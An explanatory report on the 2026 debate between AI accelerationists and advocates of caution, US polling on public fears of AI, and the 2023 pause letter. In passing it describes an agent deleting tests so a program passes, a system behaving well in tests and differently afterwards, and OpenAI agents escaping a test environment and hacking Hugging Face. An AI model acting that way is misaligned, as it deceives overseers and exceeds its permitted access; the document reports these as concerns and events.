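# Acceleration or caution in AI development: how the two camps differ on speed, safety and ethics, and what the public fears

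## The two camps and the words they use

Since 2023, company heads, investors, politicians and scientists have argued in public over how fast to develop artificial intelligence (AI). Accelerationists hold that companies should develop it as fast as possible, with few or no AI-specific rules. Advocates of caution want companies to slow down, pause, or proceed only after testing and under regulation. Much of the argument takes place in the United States, where, according to The Straits Times' *To slow down or not?*, companies do most of the leading work.

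Speed matters more now than it did in 2023, because AI has moved from answering questions to doing jobs. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that revenues from the most capable models grew by over 400% in a year. Companies are rapidly adopting agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating other software. Singal points out in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many programmers now supervise agents that write programs instead of writing them themselves.

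### Five terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The definition in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) depends only on capability, with no threshold for a model's size or the computing power used to train it, so which models qualify changes as new ones are released. In early July 2026, frontier models included Claude Fable 5, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-5.6, from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. On 16 July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which immediately topped a ranking for one kind of coding, ahead of both. (Zheng Ge describes this in Huxiu's *4700亿美元蒸发后, 美国终于暴露封杀中国AI的真实算盘* (2026), an interview in Chinese.) A law that covers only models above a fixed amount of computing power can therefore miss models its drafters meant to cover.

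Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. A single system that could keep a firm's accounts, draft its contracts and write its software, each as well as a competent professional, would come close. Definitions vary widely, and Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, uses the term "powerful AI" instead. His *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) describes a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields, able to work alone for weeks, and running in millions of copies at once. Some critics want to drop the idea altogether. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, treats AGI as speculative hype and notes that SpaceX invoked it when selling shares to the public in June 2026.

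Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best human experts in nearly every field. The world's leading chemists, generals and mathematicians would all bring it their problems, and none of them could fully check its answers. Nobody has drawn a precise line between superintelligence and AGI, which is a problem for anyone who wants to ban superintelligence by law.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims and behaviour match what people intend. If a programmer tells an agent to make a program pass all its tests, and the agent deletes the tests, it is misaligned because it followed the instruction without doing what the programmer wanted. The two camps emphasise different problems when they use the word. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, treats alignment as a form of product quality. He argues that companies already have every reason to align their models because nobody will want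 an agent that ignores instructions. Advocates of caution are concerned with a harder problem, which is that a sufficiently capable system could behave well in tests and do something else afterwards. They do not think customers would notice in time.

Recursive self-improvement is the process in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The mathematician I. J. Good described it in 1965, in a passage that *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) quotes. He argued that because designing machines is intellectual work, a machine better than people at all intellectual work could design even better machines. In a company today, the loop would start when a model writes and tests the training code for its successor. The successor would then do the same job better and faster for the next model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes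 each new generation as, in effect, a larger, smarter and faster research staff that produces the next one. In its narrowest form, the loop works through better code and chip designs. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), it can also work through data and teams of specialised agents, and it could take AI abruptly from AGI to superintelligence, especially if people are no longer involved.

Some people expect recursive self-improvement but not an intelligence explosion. One is Prakash Narayanan, a techno-optimist commentator whom Shapira questions at length in *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*. He thinks recursive self-improvement will arrive within a year, but that somebody will still have to pay for every data centre, and that this will keep any one system from taking control of the future.

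### How fast, on what proof, and at whose risk

On speed, accelerationists argue that AI will cure diseases, raise living standards and take over dangerous work, so delaying it harms people. A column in Prospect paraphrases the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen as arguing that anyone who slows AI has the blood of future generations on their hands. Others in the camp care more about China, and President Trump has said that the United States must not slow down and lose to it. Advocates of caution answer that the ability to build these systems has grown faster than the ability to control them. Josh Engels, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind in August 2026, said publicly that nobody knows how to make AI safe enough for recursive self-improvement, and that a misaligned loop could be catastrophic.

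Almost everybody agrees that an AI model should be safe before its developer releases it, but the two camps disagree over who should judge its safety. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, says companies should innovate as fast as possible but never so fast that they release unsafe products. He calls new laws to prevent this completely unnecessary. David Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser on AI, relies on lawsuits and customers to punish a company that releases an unsafe product. Advocates of caution want somebody outside the company to check a model before its release. Amodei, for example, has proposed placing an independent evaluator inside each frontier company.

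This disagreement rests on two ideas about how people learn to handle a technology. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* contrasts the precautionary principle, which puts avoiding risk ahead of acting, with the accelerationist belief that we learn only by doing. Learning by doing has worked well for most inventions, but it depends on mistakes being small enough to survive and correct. Lawsuits have the same limit, since no court can make a company pay for damage many times larger than everything it owns. So the accelerationist answer on testing is strong if AI's failures will all resemble those of other software, and weak otherwise.

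The argument over who may impose risks on whom is the angriest of the three. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he accused it and his earlier employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". His complaint is as much about consent as danger, since the people who would suffer in a catastrophe never agreed to the risk. Accelerationists reply that delay also harms people who never agreed to it, such as patients waiting for a treatment, and that safety rules would hand the technology to a few approved firms. Dossier's *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It*, a partisan essay, warns of "permanent gatekeepers". Weighing a delayed cure against a possible catastrophe depends heavily on the odds, and estimates of those differ widely. Narayanan puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2050 at zero. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but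 not from AI* reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, puts it above 10% within a decade.

### Quarrels within the camps

Scholars often count more than two groups. Oldenburg and Papyshev, in *The Stories We Govern By*, find three: people who fear an AI catastrophe, accelerationists, and critical scholars who stress the harm AI already does. Schneier on Security's *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023) made a similar division and described commercial and national-security motives alongside the fears. Two camps appear only when one sorts people by what they want done about speed, and people in the same camp have very different reasons for wanting it.

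Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is the most philosophical of the accelerationist strands. It began online in 2022 and treats faster technological progress as a moral good. Investors such as Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz share much of its outlook and also have money at stake. Their practical argument is about competition. Garry Tan, who runs the startup incubator Y Combinator, contends that small companies cannot afford to comply with safety rules, and others in this group accuse large companies of wanting the rules for that reason, according to eNCA's *Doomers and boosters* (2026). They are describing regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules that govern them to their own advantage.

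National-security hawks want speed to keep the United States ahead of China. This puts them at odds with supporters of open models. The developers of these models publish the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) so that anyone can download, run and alter the model. After the release of Kimi K3, some hawks in Washington called for sanctions, while more than 70 companies signed a statement opposing a ban on Chinese open models. Zheng regards the security argument for a ban as cover for the high prices of closed models. He may be right about some of the motives, but the risk does not depend on them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) stresses that nobody can take back an open release and that bad actors can remove its protections. The Singapore document puts open models only 3 to 12 months behind the best closed ones, so a dangerous ability that a closed model has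 today may be free to download within about a year.

Advocates of caution disagree mainly about how much to stop. Senator Bernie Sanders wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, an immediate pause on AI development until scientists have set clear safety rules, and a treaty with China. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) describes Sanders sharing a platform in September 2026 with Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist. Bannon wants slower development and a national regulator but would cut China off from American AI completely. In its 2023 open letter, the physicist Max Tegmark's Future of Life Institute also asked for a pause, meaning a halt to the training of more capable models, but only for six months.

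Pacing is a milder proposal to slow the growth of capabilities, without halting it, so that safety work can keep up. Amodei called for this in mid-September 2026, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed. This was a change of position for Amodei, who in January had recommended limited rules while the evidence came in, and stronger ones only if it showed concrete danger. Other people care more about the tests a model must pass than about speed, and would let companies go as fast as the tests allow.

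The last strand, which fits least well, includes Timnit Gebru, who once helped lead Google's work on AI ethics. She and others point to harms that AI already causes, such as biased facial recognition, mass surveillance and the environmental damage from data centres, and they want companies to answer for them. Many of them distrust talk of extinction because, in their view, predictions of ruin advertise the product's power just as promises of marvels do. Their remedies differ too, since a six-month halt in training would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased system already in use.

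By September 2026 the camps had moved somewhat closer, at least on speed. Asianet Newsable's *AI Debate* reports that Sacks told OpenAI and Anthropic to "go ahead" and slow down if they thought their unreleased models warranted it. But he would not accept regulation as a condition of a slowdown. Zuckerberg likewise says that each company should take the time it needs to train its models safely, and cites a delay of several months to Meta's own agent, Muse, but he has not endorsed a coordinated slowdown. The dispute with Amodei is therefore less about whether to slow down than about whether anyone may force a company to.

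### Doomers, decels and "at any cost"

Most of the names in this debate come from opponents. Accelerationists call people who fear an AI catastrophe "doomers" and anyone who would slow AI development a "decel", short for decelerationist. Clarke, in *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, quotes a post in which Andreessen calls the core of AI doomerism a "Berkeley lifestyle grift". Accelerationists have also called the other side a cult, while Maréchal finds cult-like beliefs behind the industry's faith in AGI.

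"Doomer" is a poor guide to what a person thinks. Dossier applies it to Amodei, who sells frontier models and in January warned against "doomerism", meaning a quasi-religious way of thinking about AI risk. The label applies equally to people who want no such models at all. The essay *some reasons to not say doomer* also objects that the label turns a conclusion someone drew from evidence, and could give up on better evidence, into a fixed part of who they are.

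The phrase "at any cost" misleads in the other direction, because few people say they would build AI whatever harm it did. Andreessen comes close in his 2023 manifesto, listing "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the ideas he attacks. But Huang rules out unsafe releases, and Sacks accepts a voluntary slowdown. Even Narayanan, who sees no chance of doom, dropped the e/acc label from his profile, and Shapira spent part of their debate asking why he would not simply go as fast as possible. Supporters of acceleration usually claim that the harms are small, or that companies and markets can handle them.

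### Eight cases

Eight cases put these positions to the test, each on a different point.

- Opinion polls: which dangers do ordinary people fear, and do they want what either camp wants on their behalf?
- The open letter of 2023: can a pause work when nobody has the power to enforce it?
- Effective accelerationism: how much does delay really cost, and does that cost outweigh the risks of speed?
- The fight over American state laws, and over federal pre-emption (a national rule that overrides them): who should write the rules, and how far does campaign money decide the matter?
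- The race with China: would a country that slowed down make itself safer, or only hand the lead to a rival?
- The proposal to test AI as regulators test aircraft: can a developer prove a model safe before release when nobody fully understands how it works?
- The summer and autumn of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, and the heads of leading companies then called for a slowdown: does a real accident change what companies do, or only what they say?
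- The schemes since proposed for limiting the pace: can anyone measure progress in AI well enough to set a limit that competitors would keep?

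## What the public fears, as measured by polls

Both camps say the public is on their side. In polls taken in autumn 2026, most Americans said AI was developing too fast and was bad for society. About half also thought it was good for them personally.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults from 24 to 28 September 2026 and asked about the pace of AI development in the United States. Labow (2026) reports in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* that 64% called it too fast and 8% too slow. Another 27% called it about right, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. About 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

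ABC News, The Washington Post and the polling company Ipsos questioned 2,545 adults from 9 to 13 October. In the poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Far more people chose "extremely bad" (17%) than "extremely good" (2%). The poll also found that 66% opposed building new data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, according to The Pulse of NH, a local news site that reprinted ABC's story in full.

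CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults from 16 to 18 September. Americans want to slow AI development, but very few want to stop it completely, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Most worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people, and most say the United States must develop AI faster than China. People who want both a slowdown and an American lead can have both only if China slows down too or is far enough behind.

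An earlier poll suggests that concern about the speed of AI development predates the public warnings that AI company heads and researchers gave in September. In *Americans and AI 2026*, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 adults for the Pew Research Center in February, and 63% said that AI was advancing too quickly, while 2% said too slowly. All three of the other polls followed the warnings, so their findings on other questions might reflect a passing alarm.

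### Hacking first, extinction last

ABC's pollsters listed things that the growth of AI might lead to and asked people how high the risk of each was. These are the shares who said "high risk".

| Danger | All adults | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% | majority | majority | majority |
| Elimination of many jobs | 65% | majority | majority | majority |
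| People unable to make their own decisions without AI | 62% | 68% | 63% | 55% |
| More economic inequality | 54% | 66% | 57% | 36% |
| Human extinction | 33% | 40% | 34% | 24% |

A third of adults see a high risk of human extinction, which is a large share, but "high" was not defined as a number. Respondents may have used it for anything from a 5% chance to one above 50%, so the 33% cannot be read as a forecast. They also rated each danger separately and were not asked which one they would deal with first.

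The ranking of fears also depends on which ones a poll lists. ABC's published ranking does not include privacy, yet 71% of the people Gottfried and colleagues surveyed expected AI to make their personal information less secure. Privacy and jobs were the top harms in an April poll of 1,001 registered voters by Fox News (2026). Political chaos was the most common fear, at 77%, in an August 2025 Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,446 adults, according to Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025). Other worries come up when people answer in their own words. Respondents in Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* wrote about losing the ability to think for themselves, and dozens of them, disproportionately younger women, mentioned AI's use of water and electricity.

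Job loss is the most consistent fear across polls. However the question is worded, about two-thirds or more of respondents expect AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates. In May, CBS News (2026) asked 2,064 adults whether AI would increase or decrease the number of jobs in the country, and 65% said decrease while 18% said increase. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* (Birnbaum, 2026) reports that 70% of the 1,397 adults Quinnipiac University reached by phone in March expected AI to reduce job opportunities. In a Gallup and Bentley University poll that asked about the next decade, the figure was nearly eight in ten, according to Semafor.

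Few Americans expect the gains that accelerationists promise. In the ABC poll, 20% saw a big chance that AI would make people more productive, and 13% saw a big chance that it would create many new jobs. Medicine is an exception, as 57% expect AI to help medical research, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania.

### Good for me, bad for everyone

Americans are much less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. In the ABC poll, 50% said AI was good for them personally and 49% said it was bad. Pew's February survey found a smaller gap, with 40% expecting AI to harm society over the next 20 years and 31% expecting it to harm them. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 and found that 48.6% saw AI as very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% saw it as that risky for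 the average American.

Most of the dangers on ABC's list would come from what other people and companies do with AI, and a helpful chatbot doesn't protect its user from them. An office worker who saves an hour a day with one may reasonably worry that her employer will need fewer staff. An accelerationist could still argue that people like the AI they know and fear the AI they read about, and the polls partly support this. About half of adults now use chatbots, and far more say that chatbots help their productivity than say they hurt it (30% against 5%, in Pew's figures).

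### Party and age

Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, though the difference is smaller than on many other political questions in the US. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too fast. In the ABC poll, 63% of Democrats called AI bad for society, while Republicans split almost evenly (47% bad, 51% good). Majorities of both parties, 80% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate AI.

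Some of the party gap has little to do with AI. Gottfried and colleagues report that between 2024 and 2026, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively rose from 54% to 74%, while among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican during that period. In an AP-NORC poll, 39% said neither party could do a good job on the subject, and about half said much the same in an ABC poll.

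Young adults use AI more than any other age group but view it the least favorably. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called it bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. Generation Z is also the most pessimistic about jobs, according to Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But young adults were slightly more optimistic about the economy in an Economist/YouGov poll cited in Draeger's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), where 22% of people under 30 expected AI to be good for the economy, compared with 17% of all adults.

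### Why the figures do not form one trend

In September, a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults found that 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough to prevent disaster*. Three weeks later, 57% called AI bad for society in the ABC poll, which Ipsos also ran. The 18-point gap reflects how many people took a side rather than a change in opinion. Half of the people in the Reuters poll were unsure or did not answer, while nearly everyone in the ABC poll picked good or bad. In Pew's February survey, which offered "equally positive and negative" as an answer, 31% chose it.

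Comparing polls that asked different questions can also make concern appear to fall when it hasn't. In August 2025, 71% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were concerned about AI putting too many people out of work permanently. In October 2026, 65% told ABC there was a high risk of AI eliminating many jobs. These figures don't establish that concern fell, because a person can be concerned about something without calling it a high risk.

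Polls on local data centres vary even more. In a Politico poll that Draeger reported in February 2026, 37% supported one and 28% opposed it, but support fell once the pollsters mentioned a higher energy bill. Annenberg's poll, which ran from mid-February to 20 March, found 49% against and 21% in favour, while Quinnipiac's mid-March phone poll found 65% opposed. By October, opposition was 72% in the ABC poll and 63% in a CNBC poll that specified a distance of 10 miles (UA.News, *63% of US voters oppose AI data centers near homes*). Opinion may well have hardened over the year, but that cannot explain the 16-point gap between Annenberg and Quinnipiac, whose interviews overlapped. Nearly a third of Annenberg's respondents took neither side, and pollsters who leave less room for that usually report both more opposition and more support.

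A trend needs the same question, put to the same kind of sample, at two or more dates. Several pollsters have such series.

- Fox News' *Voter sentiment on AI improves, but skepticism remains* compares April 2023 with June 2025. The share of voters calling AI good for society rose from 38% to 43%, and the share calling it bad barely moved (46% to 47%).
- The Napolitan News Service (2025) asked three times whether programs like ChatGPT were good or bad for America. "Good" led by 1 point in June 2023, by 20 in July 2025 and by 1 again that December.
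- Quinnipiac repeated its questions in April 2025 and March 2026. The share expecting more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points to 55%, and for education, in the figures of Quinnipiac University (2026), it went from 54% to 64%.
- Gallup (2026) reports that attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, most of all among young adults.

Together, these polls suggest that Americans warmed to AI until about the middle of 2025 and then turned against it. One series, by Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, differs on the early period. It has asked since August 2023 whether AI is more of a benefit or a risk, and the share answering "risk" has grown throughout.

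A poll's sponsor chooses its subject. In 2025 Gallup ran a survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competition against China. Semafor's *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds* (2025) reports that nearly nine in ten adults thought it at least somewhat likely that foreign governments would use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The interviews may have been sound, but the headline number concerns a danger the sponsor already cared about. A group campaigning for a pause in AI development could get an equally striking number by asking about extinction.

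### Racing China

Americans answer questions about competing with China on AI very differently depending on whether they must choose between safety and the lead. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% chose developing AI safely and 23% chose staying ahead of the rest of the world. In June, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults only how important it was for the United States to lead the world in AI. *What Americans think about the global AI race* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 43% said extremely or very important and 22% said not too or not at all important. The full results (Pew Research Center, 2026) show that another 34% said "somewhat important", so more than three-quarters attach some importance to leading. Most Americans seem to want both safety and the lead, but to prefer safety if they must choose.

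In a CNBC poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted from 14 to 18 October, 52% wanted to pause the development of advanced AI until Congress adopts safety rules, and 32% wanted to continue so as not to fall behind China, according to UA.News. Among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement, about 55% wanted to continue. Because each option included a reason, some respondents may have been reacting to the mention of Congress or China as much as to the choice between pausing and continuing.

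Many Americans also misjudge which country leads in AI. In Pew's June survey, 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, although American companies make most of the best models. Democrats are more likely than Republicans to believe that China leads (43% against 30%) but less likely to call American leadership extremely or very important (34% against 54%). The gap between age groups is wider, with 56% of people over 64 rating it that highly and 26% of those under 30. All of these polls surveyed Americans, so they don't show whether people in China would welcome a joint slowdown.

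### What better-informed people disagree about

Experts are far more hopeful than the public. In surveys that Pew ran in 2024, 56% of AI experts expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over 20 years, compared with 17% of the general public, according to The Next Web (2026). This gap is the best evidence for the view that people would fear AI less if they knew more about it, but many AI experts make their living from AI, which weakens this evidence. Experts who expect a good outcome also don't necessarily want AI developed as fast as possible. Amodei, for example, promises enormous benefits from AI but wants to slow its development.

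In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find the exact points on which informed people disagree. They took interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, which often covers science and technology, and had several language models break down what the guests said into 1,943 conclusions and the premises behind them. The models sorted the premises into five types: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. They then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones from other speakers and marked the claims that contradicted each other. A contradiction counted as a root if it would remain after the two speakers had settled all the others.

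On existential risk, which includes extinction, the disagreement was mostly about causes and the future. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements, forecasts 26%, current facts 19% and values 11%. Among the premises, current facts were the larger share at 39%, compared with 29% for causal claims and 11% for forecasts. The AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, agree about what AI can do today, and neither finds extinction acceptable. They differ over whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety work to keep pace, and whether anyone could recover from a serious failure. On jobs, forecasts made up nearly half of the root disagreements. The argument was largely about whether new work will replace the old, as it did after earlier inventions.

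The sample is narrow, since it covers only the guests of one podcast, chosen by its host. Three-quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one unstated premise that the language models had to supply, though two people checked the results for 30 speakers. The guests don't represent the public either. Their conclusions about jobs were optimistic by 66 to 36, while most Americans expect job losses. The finding still bears on the public argument, because if people who know the subject well can agree on the facts and still disagree about the danger, teaching everybody the facts would not settle it.

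### The charge of fiction and ignorance

When Fox News asked 1,003 registered voters in June 2025 for their first reaction to AI, without offering a list, 15% expressed fear, another 15% expressed distrust, and only 1% mentioned science fiction. Films may have planted fears in people who didn't mention them, and accelerationists commonly reply to the polls that the public has watched too many. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. Ron Theusch, a 58-year-old truck driver in Minnesota, brought up "Terminator" when he spoke to the AP, but his main worry was a line of self-driving trucks running up and down the interstate day and night, doing his job.

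There is more evidence for the charge of ignorance. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters in late February and early March, negative feeling about AI fell as education rose (NBC News, reprinted in The Greek Courier, 2026). Overall, 46% of those voters viewed AI negatively and 26% favourably (The Washington Times, 2026). In Fox's April poll, 54% of voters in households earning $100,000 or more had a favourable view, while 60% of women without a college degree had an unfavourable one.

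But graduates also tend to have different kinds of jobs. In the NBC poll, 77% of professional managers had used AI in the previous two months, against 50% of blue-collar workers. People who expect AI to help them at work have a reason to like it whether or not they understand it. In Research!America's survey series, the share who see AI as a risk has grown among graduates too.

The trend over time is a larger problem for the argument that fear comes mainly from unfamiliarity. If that were so, fear should have faded as people got to know the technology. Pew found that chatbot use rose from 33% of adults in 2024 to 49% in 2026, though it changed the wording of the question in between. The repeated polls show opinion getting worse over the last year of that period. New users may have become more favorable toward AI while everyone else became less so. Testing this requires interviewing the same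 people again, as the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) did in the summer with 1,241 of the 1,330 adults from its previous wave.

### No clear mandate for a pause

Advocates of caution can also read too much into the polls. In the AP-NORC poll, 64% said AI is moving too fast, as did 71% in a May Economist/YouGov poll described in Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), but neither result shows what remedy those people want. When Reuters/Ipsos asked directly about slowing down, 55% said it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, which leaves about a third with no view.

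CNBC's 52% is the strongest poll result in favor of a pause, and it is a thin majority in a poll with a margin of error of 3.1 points. Those respondents supported a pause that would end when Congress acted, which is consistent with the CBS finding that very few people want a complete stop. Such a pause is much more limited than Sanders's permanent ban on superintelligence.

Most American adults think the government is doing too little to regulate AI. The share was two-thirds in the ABC poll, 65% in Annenberg's and 74% in Quinnipiac's. But 67% of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

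## The 2023 letter asking for a six-month pause

The idea of a pause, which CNBC asked voters about in October 2026, entered public debate in March 2023 through an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. The letter is dated 22 March and became public about a week later, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model available. No company paused, but within a few weeks the dispute over the letter had produced most of the arguments that people still use for and against slowing AI down.

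### What the institute asked for

The main request in the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was that all AI laboratories stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to be public and verifiable and cover every key developer. If the companies could not arrange it quickly, governments were to impose it. Other AI research and the use of existing systems could continue.

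The institute argued that companies were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It asked whether people wanted machines to flood the news with propaganda, take over even fulfilling jobs, or outnumber and replace humanity, and said that "unelected tech leaders" should not make those decisions. It quoted OpenAI's statement that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and said that point had arrived.

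The letter proposed that during the six-month pause, developers and outside experts write shared safety rules, checked by independent auditors and strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". In that time, developers would also help governments set up new regulators, track large stocks of computing power, label synthetic media, make companies liable for harm and fund safety research. In *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), the Future of Life Institute acknowledged that this work would take longer than six months and hoped that a pause would build the political will for it.

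The letter's standard of proof is a bigger problem than its timetable. Nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large model was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", so a company that took that standard literally could not have resumed training after six months.

### Who signed, and what they expected

Kahn (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on 29 March, and the institute had counted 27,565 by 5 May. The signatories included the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had advised on the text, as well as Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the economist Daron Acemoglu. A few DeepMind researchers signed, but the institute's list of prominent signatories does not include the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. Some early signatures were fake, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open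 letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said the letter had leaked before it was ready to check signatures.

Many of the real signatories did not fully agree with what they had signed. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signatories, heard from 37 and interviewed 21. Almost none had much hope of a six-month pause, and most did not share the letter's more apocalyptic fears. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". People signed to get the attention of regulators and the public, or to give cautious companies an excuse to go slower. Only about a quarter of those contacted replied, so the rest may have supported the pause more strongly. Still, the number of signatures is poor evidence of how many experts wanted this particular pause.

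### Consent and irreversible loss

The letter's central ethical argument, contained in its phrase about unelected tech leaders, is that a few companies are imposing a risk on everybody without permission. Jacob Coxon made the same argument from consent when leaving Anthropic. *Democratising AI* (2023) describes the worry that companies decide for themselves how much risk to accept for what benefit, while competition pushes them towards reckless decisions. It compares them to BP, whose cost-cutting contributed to one of the worst environmental disasters in history.

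Taken alone, this argument would also rule out driving and chemical plants, which put pedestrians and neighbours at risk without each person's consent. Most people tolerate those risks because the damage is limited and can be repaired. The argument therefore needs a second premise, that some losses can't be repaired. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks*, points out that people learned to manage dangers such as poisonous foods, car accidents and epidemics by trial and error. Extinction would leave nobody to learn from it, so permission has to come before the act. Benjamin Rosman, one of the signatories whom Struckman and Kupiec interviewed, said that developers normally release a program, see what breaks and revise it, but that with AI there may be a future in which "you only have one shot".

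The argument is sound if the chance of such a loss is more than negligible, though it will not persuade anyone who puts that chance at zero. It does not support a six-month pause, because a pause would not involve asking anyone for consent, and the same companies would be making the same decisions when it ended. Consent requires a procedure for giving or refusing it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) proposes the ordinary democratic procedure, in which the public, rather than engineers, deliberates and decides how much risk is tolerable. That supports legislation more than a pause, but a national legislature can consent only for its own citizens, and the risk extends to people in other countries.

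### Could a pause have worked?

People could accept all of this and still think the pause was a bad idea. In September 2023, a group of forecasters, activists and researchers who all considered AI dangerous held a written debate about pausing its development. According to *Pause For Thought*, the blogger Scott Alexander's summary on Astral Codex Ten, the organisers could not find anyone to defend the simple six-month pause, although many participants had signed the letter.

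One objection was that nobody could verify a pause. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* reports that the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell complained it was unclear what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. A developer cannot be sure how capable a model will be until it has trained it, so a rule needs something measurable beforehand. The Future of Life Institute suggested using the total computation in a training run. This is workable in principle because a very large run needs many specialised chips, which governments can monitor. But as methods improve, more of the models the rule is meant to cover will fall below a fixed limit, and Nora Belrose, who opposed the pause, expected developers to look for such loopholes. That would hardly have mattered over six months. The more immediate problem was that in March 2023 there were no inspectors to check compliance,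 and the institute did not say who should do it.

Critics also objected that rivals would continue. The institute answered that six months is too short for anyone to catch up, but this is more convincing about China than about OpenAI's American competitors. A limit set at GPT-4 would have held back only OpenAI, which had already reached it, while everyone else could keep training up to the same level. Spinellis, in *The hypocritical call to pause giant AI*, pointed out that many signatories had links to companies that would gain from this. Musk's role added to the suspicion, because he had co-founded OpenAI and left on bad terms, and PC Gamer reports that the Musk Foundation was the institute's largest listed donor in 2021. A bad motive doesn't make the proposal wrong, but a fairer pause would have covered every large training run.

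The most technical objection is that a pause would let unused computing power build up, creating a "compute overhang". AI improves through better methods and better chips, and a pause in training would slow work on methods slightly and work on chips hardly at all. When the pause ended, companies could all start on much larger models at once, and progress that would have come in small steps would come in one jump. Small steps are safer because researchers can find the faults in one model before the next arrives.

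The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two and a half years, it would grow 16-fold in ten years but only about 15% in six months. Companies could also stockpile chips during a pause, which would have made the real jump somewhat larger. Even so, the jump is mainly an objection to long pauses.

There is little historical evidence that technologies jump ahead after a pause, even a long one. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search through several hundred graphs of technological progress that found no good example. The closest was the land speed record, which made little progress between 1939 and 1963 while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Drivers then put jet engines in cars, and the record rose rapidly for two years but didn't quite return to its old trend. AI Impacts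 suggests that jumps are rare because governments seldom lift a ban completely, investors and skilled people leave a banned field, and the makers of its main input lose customers. These explanations are reasonable for a ban lasting years, but these effects would have had little time to operate in a six-month pause with a fixed end. The proposed pause therefore avoids this objection mostly because of its length.

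Continuing without a pause does not guarantee gradual progress either. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, points out that once a company has trained a model, the chips it used become available to run many copies. A system that could design better algorithms and chips might then cause a sudden jump in capability.

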